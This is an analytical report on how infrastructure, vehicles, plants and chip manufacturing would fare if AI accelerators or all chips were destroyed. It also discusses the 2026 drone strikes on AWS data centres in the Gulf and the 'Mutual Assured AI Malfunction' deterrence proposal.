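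Even if a CPU can process enough pictures, each result may arrive too late. Suppose a bottling line moves 20 bottles a second past a camera, and a network needs 4 billion multiplications to check each one. A CPU core that does 10 billion a second takes 0.4 seconds per bottle, so eight cores working on different bottles can keep up. But each bottle has moved eight places by the time its result is ready. If the arm that removes bad bottles is only three places from the camera, the factory must move the arm or run the line at less than half speed.

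Most factory robots don't need to recognise anything. A welding arm repeats a path that a technician has programmed, and CPUs and microcontrollers calculate the movement of each joint. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Most would probably keep working after a middle loss, but a wide loss would stop those with a PC-type controller.

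Robots that pick mixed goods out of a bin, however, need a neural network to find each object and choose where to grip it. Those that use a graphics card would stop working after a middle loss. People could do the picking if the warehouse could hire enough of them and had left them room to work.

Warehouse robots may also depend on a central computer. Amazon said in 2025 that it had a million robots and was introducing an AI model called DeepFleet to plan their routes. It expected the model to cut travel times by 10%. If a narrow loss removed the model and Amazon went back to its earlier planning software, trips would take about 11% longer. A warehouse without older software might have to stop its robots, even though their own chips still worked.

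### Mines and farms

Mining companies operate a few thousand driverless trucks. Komatsu's have been in commercial use since 2008, before companies used GPUs to run neural networks in vehicles. These trucks follow stored routes using satellite positioning and detect obstacles with radar or lasers. Newer models may also use cameras and neural networks, which usually run on a system on a chip.

The central software at the mine that assigns routes and keeps the trucks apart can run on CPUs. A truck that loses contact with it stops, because it no longer receives the other trucks' routes. Many of the trucks still have a cab, so a person could drive them, but a mine that has been driverless for ten years may have few drivers left.

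Farm machines usually have an easier fallback. John Deere's See & Spray system looks for weeds with cameras and sprays only where it finds them. It has used Nvidia's Jetson modules, which would survive a middle loss. After a wide loss, a farmer with an older tractor and sprayer could spray the whole field. Deere said the system cut customers' herbicide use by 59% on average in 2024, so spraying everything would take about 2.4 times as much.

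### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis run their driving software in the car, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second and can't wait for a braking command from a data centre. Many driverless cars use a system on a chip, such as Nvidia's Drive Orin, and would keep working after a middle loss, while any that rely on separate GPUs would stop. Waymo, the largest US operator, publishes little about the chips in its cars, so it is unclear whether they would keep working.

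The cars still rely on servers to match them with passengers and on remote staff to advise them when they get stuck. CPUs can do the server work, so the taxis could probably continue after a narrow loss. The company would lose the GPUs it uses for training and simulation, and might suspend the service as a precaution.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed what can go wrong when many driverless cars need help at once. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that the cars should have treated dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, but many froze instead. The remote staff had more requests than they could handle, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by *Fast Company*. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move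 about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

The cars' own chips were working during the power cut, so losing them could be worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 Baidu taxis stopped in the city because of what police called a "system malfunction". Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Nobody was hurt. The police didn't explain the malfunction, so it isn't clear whether the fault was in the cars or in something they all relied on.

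Waymo's cars have a backup computer that can bring them to a safe stop if the main one fails, but both would be destroyed if both contained AI circuits. The microcontrollers that operate the brakes would survive. They would either stop the car or let it roll, depending on how the manufacturer had programmed them to respond when commands ceased.

Few people would lose their usual transport, because robotaxis are a tiny share of the world's cars, which number well over a billion. Waymo has more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and makes about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to GSMinfo. Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis in early 2026.

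### Driver assistance and trains

Driver assistance is far more common. Mobileye, an Israeli company, says more than 200 million vehicles contain its chips, which read images from a camera behind the windscreen and can trigger emergency braking or help with steering. These systems on a chip don't need a remote model, so only a wide loss would stop them working. Drivers could continue without assistance, since microcontrollers run the engine and anti-lock brakes.

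For cars with driver assistance, the main danger would come at the moment of failure. A driver who has let the car steer may need two seconds to take over, and at 110 km/h the car travels about 61 metres in that time. In some newer cars, a single computer runs driver assistance and other functions, so those cars might not start again after a wide loss.

Driverless trains need AI much less because they follow a track. Lille in France has had them since 1983. Signalling computers keep the trains apart by recording which sections of track are occupied, which CPUs or even simple relays can do. In one example from NIST, a railway's supervisory system stops a train before it enters a flooded section, which requires a water sensor and a rule.

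| Machine | Narrow loss | Middle loss | Wide loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection cameras | Work, unless they send pictures to the cloud | Many PC-based systems stop | Most stop |
| Robots on fixed paths | Work | Work | Many stop |
| Picking robots | Mostly work | Those with graphics cards stop | Most stop |
| Driverless mining trucks | Work | Mostly work | Many stop |
| Weed-spotting sprayers | Work | Mostly work | Stop |
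| Driverless taxis | Probably work | Those with separate GPUs stop | Nearly all stop |
| Driver assistance | Works | Works | Most camera systems stop |
| Driverless trains | Work | Work | Depends on the control computers |

### How much control plants have given to AI

Nobody seems to have counted the plants where AI adjusts equipment directly. In several published examples, it only advises operators. At a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, a pilot system predicted five potential problems an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. Operators would still get the alarms if they lost the system.

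Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes a more established system at two Evonik chemical plants in Germany and Belgium. The company built its AI models from more than a million simulations, so most of the heavy computing is already done and CPUs may be enough to run them. In one process, average daily steam use fell by 6% after operators began using a display based on the models. Operators review each recommendation before acting on it, but Evonik is working on sending the results straight to the control system.

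AI agents already control a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas at the Fadhili gas plant of Aramco, the Saudi oil company, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. The agents learned by trial and error in a simulator, and early results show steam use down by 10–15%. Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, has completed a trial of AI-run operations in a working plant and plans further tests, according to WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026).

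The agents at Fadhili work through the plant's existing control system and leave its safety functions unchanged. If the agents failed, operators could probably return to the old control methods, though the plant would then use 11–18% more steam. The agents may not need an accelerator, because their learning method takes much less computation than the large neural networks behind chatbots.

CISA advises every plant to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run a plant by hand. Its advice doesn't show how many plants have a working fallback.

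Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA suggests asking the seller whether such a device can work without one. A pump controller that relied on instructions from an AI model hosted by its maker could stop if the accelerators running that model were destroyed, even if its own microcontroller was undamaged.

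## Losing every chip, and rebuilding after either loss

After a narrow loss, a technician could probably get that pump running again, because its microcontroller would still work. After a total loss, the microcontroller, its spare and the laptop used to program it would all be dead. Because every chip would fail at once, the order in which services stopped would depend mostly on what people had stored, such as water in tanks and cash in wallets.

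Nobody seems to have studied the loss of every chip. The closest official account is *Critical National Infrastructures*, a 2008 report by the EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up to examine electromagnetic pulses. Its scenario is milder, since some electronics in the affected area would survive and equipment elsewhere would still work. The Commission also found that no existing model could simulate how a whole country's infrastructures affect one another. The report is therefore better evidence of which services depend on which than of how long each would last.

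### The first seconds

Electricity would fail almost at once, because power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. The EMP Commission explains that when one station breaks down, control systems detect the drop and, within seconds, automatically order others to produce more. The US National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) describes control centres that keep the grid's frequency steady by sending commands to power plants. If every chip were lost, those commands would stop. Many plants have valves that close when their control signal disappears, so most generators would stop within seconds of one another. A few old hydroelectric stations with mechanical speed governors might keep running.

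Some plants would damage themselves as they stopped. In a steam power station, the controls normally limit fuel and air so that the boiler doesn't make steam faster than water can circulate through its tubes. If the controls fail in certain ways, the tubes can overheat, or water can reach the turbine and break its blades.

At the Pembroke refinery in Wales in 1994, lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds and pumps kept tripping. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel with no outlet until the unit exploded. Britain lost about a tenth of its refining capacity, and the downtime lasted four and a half months. Losing every chip would stop the pumps too, which makes that accident less likely. But operators would have only mechanical gauges to monitor hot vessels and relief valves to protect them.

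Most cars built since the 1980s use microcontrollers to time the fuel and the spark, so their engines would cut out. Drivers could usually still steer and brake, with more effort. Older diesel lorries and tractors with mechanical fuel pumps would keep running.

The telephone network would stop working, because phones, base stations and exchanges all use chips to handle calls. Exchanges have backup batteries for power cuts, but these would not help because the equipment they power would have failed.

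### The next few hours

Towns that store water on high ground would still have running water until their tanks emptied, though the upper floors of tall buildings that rely on pumps would lose it sooner. A tank holding a normal day's supply might run out in less than a day if people filled their baths.

An incident near San Diego in November 1999 gives some idea of what water companies would face. Radar on a ship 25 miles offshore interfered with the wireless links that two utilities used to control their valves. Technicians had to travel to remote sites and work the water and gas valves by hand. The county water authority later wrote that their work had averted a possible "catastrophic failure" of an aqueduct system carrying about 3 million cubic metres a day. The same job would be much harder after the loss of every chip, because most of the technicians' trucks wouldn't start and nobody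 could phone them to say where to go.

In hospitals, ventilators and infusion pumps would stop immediately. Staff could replace them with hand-squeezed bags and gravity drips, as they could after a wide loss, but every patient on a machine would need help at the same time. Oxygen would still flow from a pressurised tank through mechanical valves. Most backup generators have electronic controllers, so the wards would probably be dark at night unless an engineer could start an older diesel generator by hand.

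Card payments would stop immediately, since the microcontroller in the card would be destroyed. Shops could accept cash until customers ran out of it, which might happen within an afternoon where most people pay by card. Bank records on magnetic disks might survive, but a disk drive can't read them without its chips. Flash memory is itself a chip, so anything stored only on flash would be lost.

### The next few days

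Filling stations would still have fuel underground, but their pumps wouldn't work. People could use hand pumps to get some of it out for the old diesel engines. Refineries and pipelines would have stopped, so this fuel would have to last until someone restarted them.

Food would run short in cities within days. Supermarkets keep little in reserve because lorries arrive daily, and the warehouses that supply them depend on refrigeration and stock-control computers. Farms and grain stores would still have food, but few vehicles could move it.

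These shortages would make one another worse. The EMP Commission traces what a telephone site needs in a long power cut. When its batteries run down, it needs a generator, fuel, a lorry to bring more fuel and a way to pay for it. The technicians who maintain it need food and water. Grid operators also need working communications to balance electricity supply and demand. Engineers can repair an ordinary breakdown because most of this chain still works. If every chip were lost, each part of the chain would need its own repairs, and restoring the fuel supply, for example, would not fix a telephone exchange whose circuit boards were dead.

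The real sequence would probably include surprises. In 1991, workers accidentally cut one fibre-optic cable in the New York area. The cut blocked 60% of calls into and out of the city, disabled air traffic control from Washington to Boston and crippled the New York Mercantile Exchange. According to the Commission, nobody had thought these connections important enough to plan for.

### Repairing equipment without chips

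After a narrow loss, pumps and power lines keep their controls, and many other services can fall back on CPUs. A total loss destroys both the controls and the CPUs. In the earlier test of whether ordinary servers could take over a job, the number of free servers, *c*, would then be zero.

Repair crews would have the same problem. To replace a dead controller, a technician needs a new controller, a computer to program it and usually a digital meter to test the wiring, all of which contain chips. Crews could instead rebuild the simplest controls from switches, relays and mechanical floats, much as engineers did before microprocessors. A float valve, for example, can keep a tank full without electronics. An oil refinery would be harder to run without chips. The EMP Commission says that most plants with control systems like a refinery's would be difficult or impossible to run safely or economically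 by hand.

There would also be too few people to run and repair the systems. Automation has let companies manage with small workforces, and the Commission points out that few of those workers know how to operate the systems manually. Companies size their maintenance crews for routine work and borrow others after a disaster, but those other crews would be busy at home. Recovery plans also tend to assume that transport works. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US grounded all civilian aircraft, and organisations that had expected to fly in specialists couldn't. The Commission thought that parts of the US grid could be out for months to more than a year after an electromagnetic pulse. A total loss would take longer to repair, because there would be no undamaged region to send spare parts.

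### Making chips without chips

Chip factories couldn't make replacements, because they need working chips to run. Chips control the motors and robots that carry silicon wafers between hundreds of machines, and they keep the temperatures, pressures and positions in each machine within narrow limits. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print patterns on the wafers with extreme ultraviolet light. All of these machines would stop working, and ASML couldn't build new ones because its own factory and its suppliers' factories would have stopped too.

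A chip factory also needs services from outside. The essayist Gwern writes in *Slowing Moore's Law* that one factory needs 55 to 65 megawatts of power and that some have more than 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water. Most of the essay's figures are over ten years old, and newer factories can be much larger. The grid couldn't supply a factory with steady power until it had controllers again, and those controllers would need chips from a factory.

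Survivors could break this circle, since people once made chips without having any. Engineers built the first integrated circuits around 1960. Intel's first microprocessor, sold in 1971, had only about 2,300 transistors, and staff cut its patterns by hand from red plastic film. A chip like that can control a water tank. Survivors could make simple chips in small batches, use them to control better machines, and then make better chips with those machines.

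Unlike the engineers of 1960, they would know which methods work and would have the buildings, lenses and vacuum chambers of the defunct factories. But many of the instructions would be in files that nobody could open. Gwern also argues that chips became cheap only because factories made them in enormous numbers, and that without such factories people would make them by hand in small quantities. Simple controllers would plausibly take years and today's processors decades, but there is no good evidence for either figure.

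A wide loss would cause many of the same problems. Most microcontrollers would survive, but many factory machines also depend on a PC-type processor that would be lost. Engineers could at least remove older processors from other equipment and try to restart some production lines.

### Calculating the masks

If only AI accelerators were destroyed, the chip factories would still have their power, water and machines. But their on-site data centres might lose some GPUs, and one step of chipmaking has partly moved to GPUs.

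To print a layer of a chip, a factory shines light through or off a patterned plate called a mask. Many of the features are smaller than the wavelength of the light, so the light spreads and the printed shapes differ from those on the mask. For example, corners come out round and lines too short. A computer has to calculate a distorted mask that will print the right shapes. A single chip has trillions of these shapes, Nvidia's Vivek Singh says in DCD's *TSMC and Synopsys use Nvidia cuLitho in chip production*.

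In the usual method, optical proximity correction, the computer simulates what a mask would print, compares the result with the design, moves the edges of the shapes and runs the simulation again. If a line should be 40 nanometres wide and the simulation gives 36, the computer widens the line on the mask. This change affects how the neighbouring lines print, so the computer has to check those as well.

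Inverse lithography works backwards from the design. It looks for the mask *M* that makes

*E = Σ (P(M) − D)²*

as small as possible. At each point, *D* is 1 if the design has a feature there and 0 if it doesn't, *P(M)* is what the simulation says the mask would print, and the sum covers all the points. The best masks often have curved shapes, which take more computing than straight edges.

For decades, factories did all this on CPUs. NVIDIA says the full set of masks for one chip can take 30 million or more hours of CPU time, which is about a month of nonstop work for 40,000 CPUs.

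The move to GPUs began with trials in 2020, when inverse-lithography simulations ran 10 times as fast, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Up Computational Lithography With The Power And Parallelism Of GPUs*. Earlier improvements to CPUs and their software had given gains of two to four times. But if simulation takes 90% of the time and only that step is sped up, the whole job can't run more than 10 times as fast. Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys therefore moved other steps to GPUs too, including the handling of the shapes.

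TSMC reported that its mask calculations then ran 45 times as fast for curved shapes and almost 60 times as fast for shapes with straight edges, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's 'cuLitho' Computational Lithography Adopted By TSMC and Synopsys For Production Use*. NVIDIA says 350 servers with H100 GPUs can replace 40,000 CPU servers, but another of its pages gives 500 GPU servers. All these figures come from companies that developed or sell the system.

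TSMC was moving the GPU software into production in 2024. Synopsys has also adopted it, and ASML has tested it. It is unclear how much of TSMC's mask work now runs on GPUs, but TSMC's choice matters more than any other chipmaker's because it makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips.

Losing those GPUs would delay new designs but wouldn't stop production. A factory calculates a mask once and then uses it to print many wafers, so it could keep making any chip whose masks already exist, including Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, which had begun shipping by autumn 2026. For later designs, TSMC could go back to calculating masks on CPUs. Nvidia says a mask that took two weeks on CPUs takes one night on GPUs, and that factories using GPUs can produce three to five times as many masks a day. Going back would therefore add weeks to a design that already takes years. The switch would be harder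 if TSMC had scrapped its old servers to save space, but it could rent or buy others, since CPUs and the factories that make them would have survived.

### How long replacement would take

A first estimate of the time needed to replace the world's data-centre accelerators is

*T = S/q*,

where *S* is the stock that existed before the loss and *q* is a year's output.

The quarterly sales estimates in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* add up to about 9.2 million chips by the end of September 2024. The total reached about 20.7 million by the end of 2025, so about 11.5 million chips were sold in the last 15 months, or roughly 9 million a year. At that rate, replacing all 20.7 million chips would take about 2.3 years. Both totals use the old figures for Amazon, but correcting them hardly changes that estimate.

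Counting chips overstates how long rebuilding would take, because a new chip does more work than an old one. By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s and were running the equivalent of 16 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that chips are installed three months after they are sold, which implies sales of about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter, a rate of 16 million a year.

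| Method | Stock | Yearly output | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 20.7 million | About 9 million | 2.3 years |
| Computing power, with steady output | 20 million H100-equivalents | 16 million | 15 months |
| Computing power, with growing output | 20 million H100-equivalents | 16 million at first, growing 2.5 times a year | About 9 months |

The last row assumes that the computing power companies add each quarter keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI reports it has since 2024. Starting from 4 million, the next three quarters would bring about 5.0, 6.3 and 8.0 million, for a total of 19.3 million. Whenever output doubles every nine months, factories make as much in the next nine months as in all the years before.

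Output was still growing quickly in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, half as much as the whole industry had sold in the last quarter of 2025.

Continued growth would depend mainly on memory and packaging. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They also need advanced packaging, in which TSMC places the processor and memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

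Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that in 2025 four big designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of the kinds of packaging and memory that AI chips need, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor silicon. TSMC therefore couldn't speed up recovery much by making AI processors instead of phone chips, because it would lack the capacity to package them. It can add packaging lines, and it raised its packaging capacity nearly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Memory may be harder to expand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) calls it perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025, when demand from AI was already raising memory prices for phones, cars and games consoles. A rush to replace every accelerator would raise those prices further.

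Manufacturing time would also limit the response at first. The factory makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If TSMC started extra wafers on the day of the loss, customers would wait nearly four months for the chips. Chips already in production would arrive sooner. Companies could also use chips they had bought but not yet installed, since a narrow loss would spare them. At the end of 2025, these uninstalled chips amounted to perhaps 4 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the computing power of all installed chips.

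The nine-month figure depends on buyers still being able to pay. AI companies would have lost the chips that earn much of their income, and investors might not fund replacements if they feared another strike. The factories' capacity would make no difference under a lasting ban like the one Yudkowsky imagined.

Essential services could recover long before the total stock of chips did if governments gave them the first new ones. Switzerland's weather forecasts run on 168 GPUs, which amount to about ten minutes of the world's GPU output at the 2025 rate.

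## What a strike on data centres would hit

Most AI accelerators are in data centres run by a few large American companies. Some of those sites run little except AI, while others also hold the ordinary servers that banks, hospitals and governments rent. An attack on a shared site could stop a bank's payments as well as a chatbot. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Persian Gulf in 2026, most of the reported failures were in ordinary computing services.

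### Who owns the accelerators

Epoch AI's figures imply that Google held more than a quarter of the world's data-centre accelerators by late 2025, not counting the Nvidia chips it had bought, because it kept nearly all the chips it designed. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together probably own well over half of the world's AI computing power.

Most of that computing power is in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the US had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. Its list covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total. The largest machine on the list in March 2025 was Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 accelerators and a power demand of about 300 megawatts.

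Companies have since built much larger sites. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected five US campuses to reach about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) each during 2026, though projects of this size often run late. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Its first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), and the whole campus could eventually reach five gigawatts.

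A one-gigawatt campus would hold only about 3% to 5% of the world's accelerators. An accelerator needs roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and the rest of the server, so the 20 million or so delivered by late 2025 need 20 to 30 gigawatts. Losing five one-gigawatt campuses would leave at least three-quarters of the world's accelerators running. The loss considered in this report is therefore far larger than an attack on a few well-known sites would cause.

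### AI campuses and cloud regions

An AI campus is a site built mainly to train and run AI models. During training, thousands of accelerators have to exchange results constantly, so companies put them close together. No customer is waiting for each training step, so a company can choose a remote place with cheap land and plenty of electricity.

A cloud region is a group of data centres where customers rent computing of all kinds. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has 39 regions, each with at least three availability zones. Each zone is a separate data centre or group of data centres, and the zones in a region are all within 100 km of one another. Customers often want a region nearby because distance delays each message, and a banking app may send many messages to its database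 before it can show a balance.

Cloud companies put accelerators in these regions too. A hospital that keeps its records in a cloud region may want to run its AI software there as well, on accelerators that may share a building, power supply, cooling equipment and network with the servers holding the records. A server hall without power or cooling has to shut down, whatever chips are in it. Nobody publishes how accelerators are divided between cloud regions and AI campuses, so it is hard to estimate how much ordinary computing an attack on accelerators would destroy.

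AI campuses also contain ordinary computers. A common accelerator server has eight GPUs and two CPUs, and some newer designs have one CPU for every two GPUs. At those ratios, the world's 20 million accelerators share servers with about 5 to 10 million CPUs. Losing those CPUs would do little extra harm, because most only prepare data for the accelerators beside them. Losing a campus's storage could matter more if it held the only copy of a half-trained model or a customer's files.

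AI services also need ordinary servers elsewhere. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, CPU servers check the password, look up the earlier conversation and record the use for billing. If an attack destroyed the accelerators but spared those servers, customers could still log in and read their old conversations. Nobody could reach the accelerators if the attack destroyed the login servers, even if the accelerators themselves were undamaged. In a milder, accidental case in October 2025, the failure of one AWS database left customers struggling to start new servers.

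### The attacks of 1 March 2026

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone landed close to one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The UAE region lost two of its three zones, and Bahrain lost one to a power failure.

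Explosions caused only part of the damage. AWS said in a notice quoted by The National (2026) that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that firefighting had in some cases caused water damage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* summarises an internal Amazon document obtained by Business Insider. In one building that took a direct hit, 14 racks of servers were out of service and five more were affected, water leaked in and the cooling failed. A second building had a small fire. These figures are second-hand, but a large data centre has hundreds of racks or more, so the drones themselves seem to have wrecked few servers, with much of the harm coming from water, heat and lost power.

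AWS designs its regions to survive the loss of one zone. If three equal zones share a customer's work, each can be at most two-thirds full, so that the other two have room for its share if it fails. If two zones fail, the third has room for only half the work, and it would also need up-to-date copies of the data.

According to Tom's Hardware, the businesses that reported problems included three large banks (Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank), the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and the taxi and delivery app Careem. AP called the disruption localised and limited compared with earlier AWS failures caused by software. Drone damage stays at the site that was hit and doesn't spread through systems that regions share, as a software fault can.

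Customers had to decide what to do before they knew the cause. AWS at first described the trouble as a local power problem. It confirmed the drone strikes nearly 36 hours after first reporting disruption, according to The Stack. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that it had fully recovered, according to Centrum.cz. The move worked because Amazon had undamaged servers elsewhere and Careem could still copy what it needed.

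### Recovery and later strikes

AWS estimated early on that recovery could take at least a day, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. By 30 April the company expected repairs to take several more months.

The war continued while engineers worked. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. Accounts of the later attacks there differ. Centrum.cz mentions drone activity on 24 March and a fire reported on 1 April, while CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates the initial attack to 30 April. That date must be wrong for the first attack, because AWS had reported damage in Bahrain in early March.

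On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) noted that nobody could independently verify this at the time. CNN later reported the attack as fact and said satellite images showed extensive damage to the site. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had been offline for about three months by then, so the missiles can't have interrupted many services.

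On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore customer data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two zones more than six months after an outage it had hoped to fix within days. Markovic (2026) quotes AWS's notices in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

Most of AWS's UAE customers had already moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). AWS hasn't said how many customers lost data or what they lost.

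One of the biggest differences between an airstrike and the loss of accelerators alone is that an airstrike can destroy the only copy of a file, which new chips can't restore.

### Two strikes in Tehran

Both Iran and the United States attacked data centres in the region. CNN counted at least five attacked by early August, one of them in Iran.

The best-documented Iranian case is the strike on the data centre at Sharif University of Technology. *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (News, 2026), citing Iran's Fars News Agency, dates the strike to the evening of 5 April. According to Al Jazeera, the university's president said the centre had spent two years training AI models in Persian and served hundreds of Iranian companies. He believed the attackers wanted to stop Iran from developing AI.

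This site sounds more like an AI target than any other hit in the war, but the president said the strike also disabled the university's websites and online services. Al Jazeera's satellite images confirm that a campus building was damaged, and the damage was still visible on 12 June. The images can't show what hardware was inside, and the account of what it did comes only from the Iranian side.

Reports conflict about what another strike in Tehran, on 11 March, hit. Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) cites an Iranian news agency that described the target as an administrative building linked to Bank Sepah, a large state bank. The Jerusalem Post called it the bank's data centre and said the strike had disrupted military salary payments. Bank Sepah's online banking was down that day, but its cards still worked. An apparent cyberattack had hit the bank the day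 before, so it is unclear how much of the disruption the strike caused.

### How much of the damage concerned AI

The published evidence suggests that AI was a small part of what the Gulf strikes disrupted, although CNN's headline described the targets as AI data centres. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) lists the services that AWS said were affected, which are general-purpose ones such as rented servers, file storage and databases. Amazon prioritised storage and one of the databases because many other services depended on them.

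AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon planned both before the rush to build data centres for AI, though it may have added accelerators since. The affected server service also rents out servers with GPUs, so some AI work probably stopped. Amazon hasn't said how many accelerators it lost.

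Military AI is a possible exception. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military uses AWS for some computing, including running Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, and that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected this computing. A US Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that sensitive government work runs only in facilities inside the United States, but that some contractors' data may have been at the damaged sites.

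The Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, and disrupting the Gulf's economy also suited Iran. Because Iran wasn't trying to destroy accelerators and spare everything else, the strikes are little evidence of how selective a careful attacker could be. They are better evidence of what happens to a shared building when someone attacks it because of one tenant. Data centres aren't marked to show which of them run AI. Andrew Reddie, who teaches public policy at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar point about military data, telling CNN that data centres "don't carry a sticker" to show which of them hold it.

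### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments use the threat of such attacks to prevent a dangerous AI race. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

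Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if one country built AI far more capable than people, it might gain lasting power over all the others, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Other countries would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expects this has less to gain from racing ahead, so each side holds back. They think large AI powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are much easier to disrupt than to protect.

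In the sabotage they describe, a government might begin with spying, then secretly interfere with a rival's training runs and launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed.

Two of their recommendations would limit the harm to civilians. They suggest building large AI data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. They also want governments to distinguish AI projects that could upset the balance of power from ordinary AI services, and to make clear that they would not target the ordinary services.

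The distinction between projects is hard to apply to hardware, because a company can use the same accelerators to answer customers' questions in the afternoon and train its next model overnight. Corrupting the training run might leave the customers' service working, but bombing the accelerators would stop both. The paper's concern for civilians is therefore much easier to respect at the lower levels of escalation than at the top.

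Critics have mostly questioned whether the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the US policy institute RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. An attack on data centres inside the US or China could start a war between nuclear powers, and a rival may not believe that any government would take that risk.

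Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, raises a different problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Governments may not be able to tell when a rival is close to a breakthrough. They can count chips and photograph buildings, but they can't see a new algorithm from above, and a project could spread its work over many sites. A government might miss the dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that governments can also use spies and hackers, and that AI companies are poor at keeping secrets.

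Arnold's objection matters for hospitals and banks as well as for deterrence. A government that is unsure which campus holds the dangerous project may attack every large cluster it can find, rather than that campus alone, and some of those clusters would be in cloud regions.

Iran's attacks during the Gulf war don't seem to have scared many builders away. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of large Gulf AI projects has mostly continued, despite higher insurance costs and some delays. One consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new investment in the region. The war wasn't a test of MAIM, though, because Iran never said it would stop attacking if the UAE stopped building AI.

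### Whether remote campuses would make a strike more selective

Moving AI to remote campuses would make an attack more selective. A missile that hit a campus in a desert would be much less likely to destroy a bank's database or a hospital's records than one that hit a cloud region, and fewer people would live nearby. Remote siting would not protect the services that ran on the campus itself, such as chatbots and automatic note-taking for doctors, and these would be the main civilian losses.

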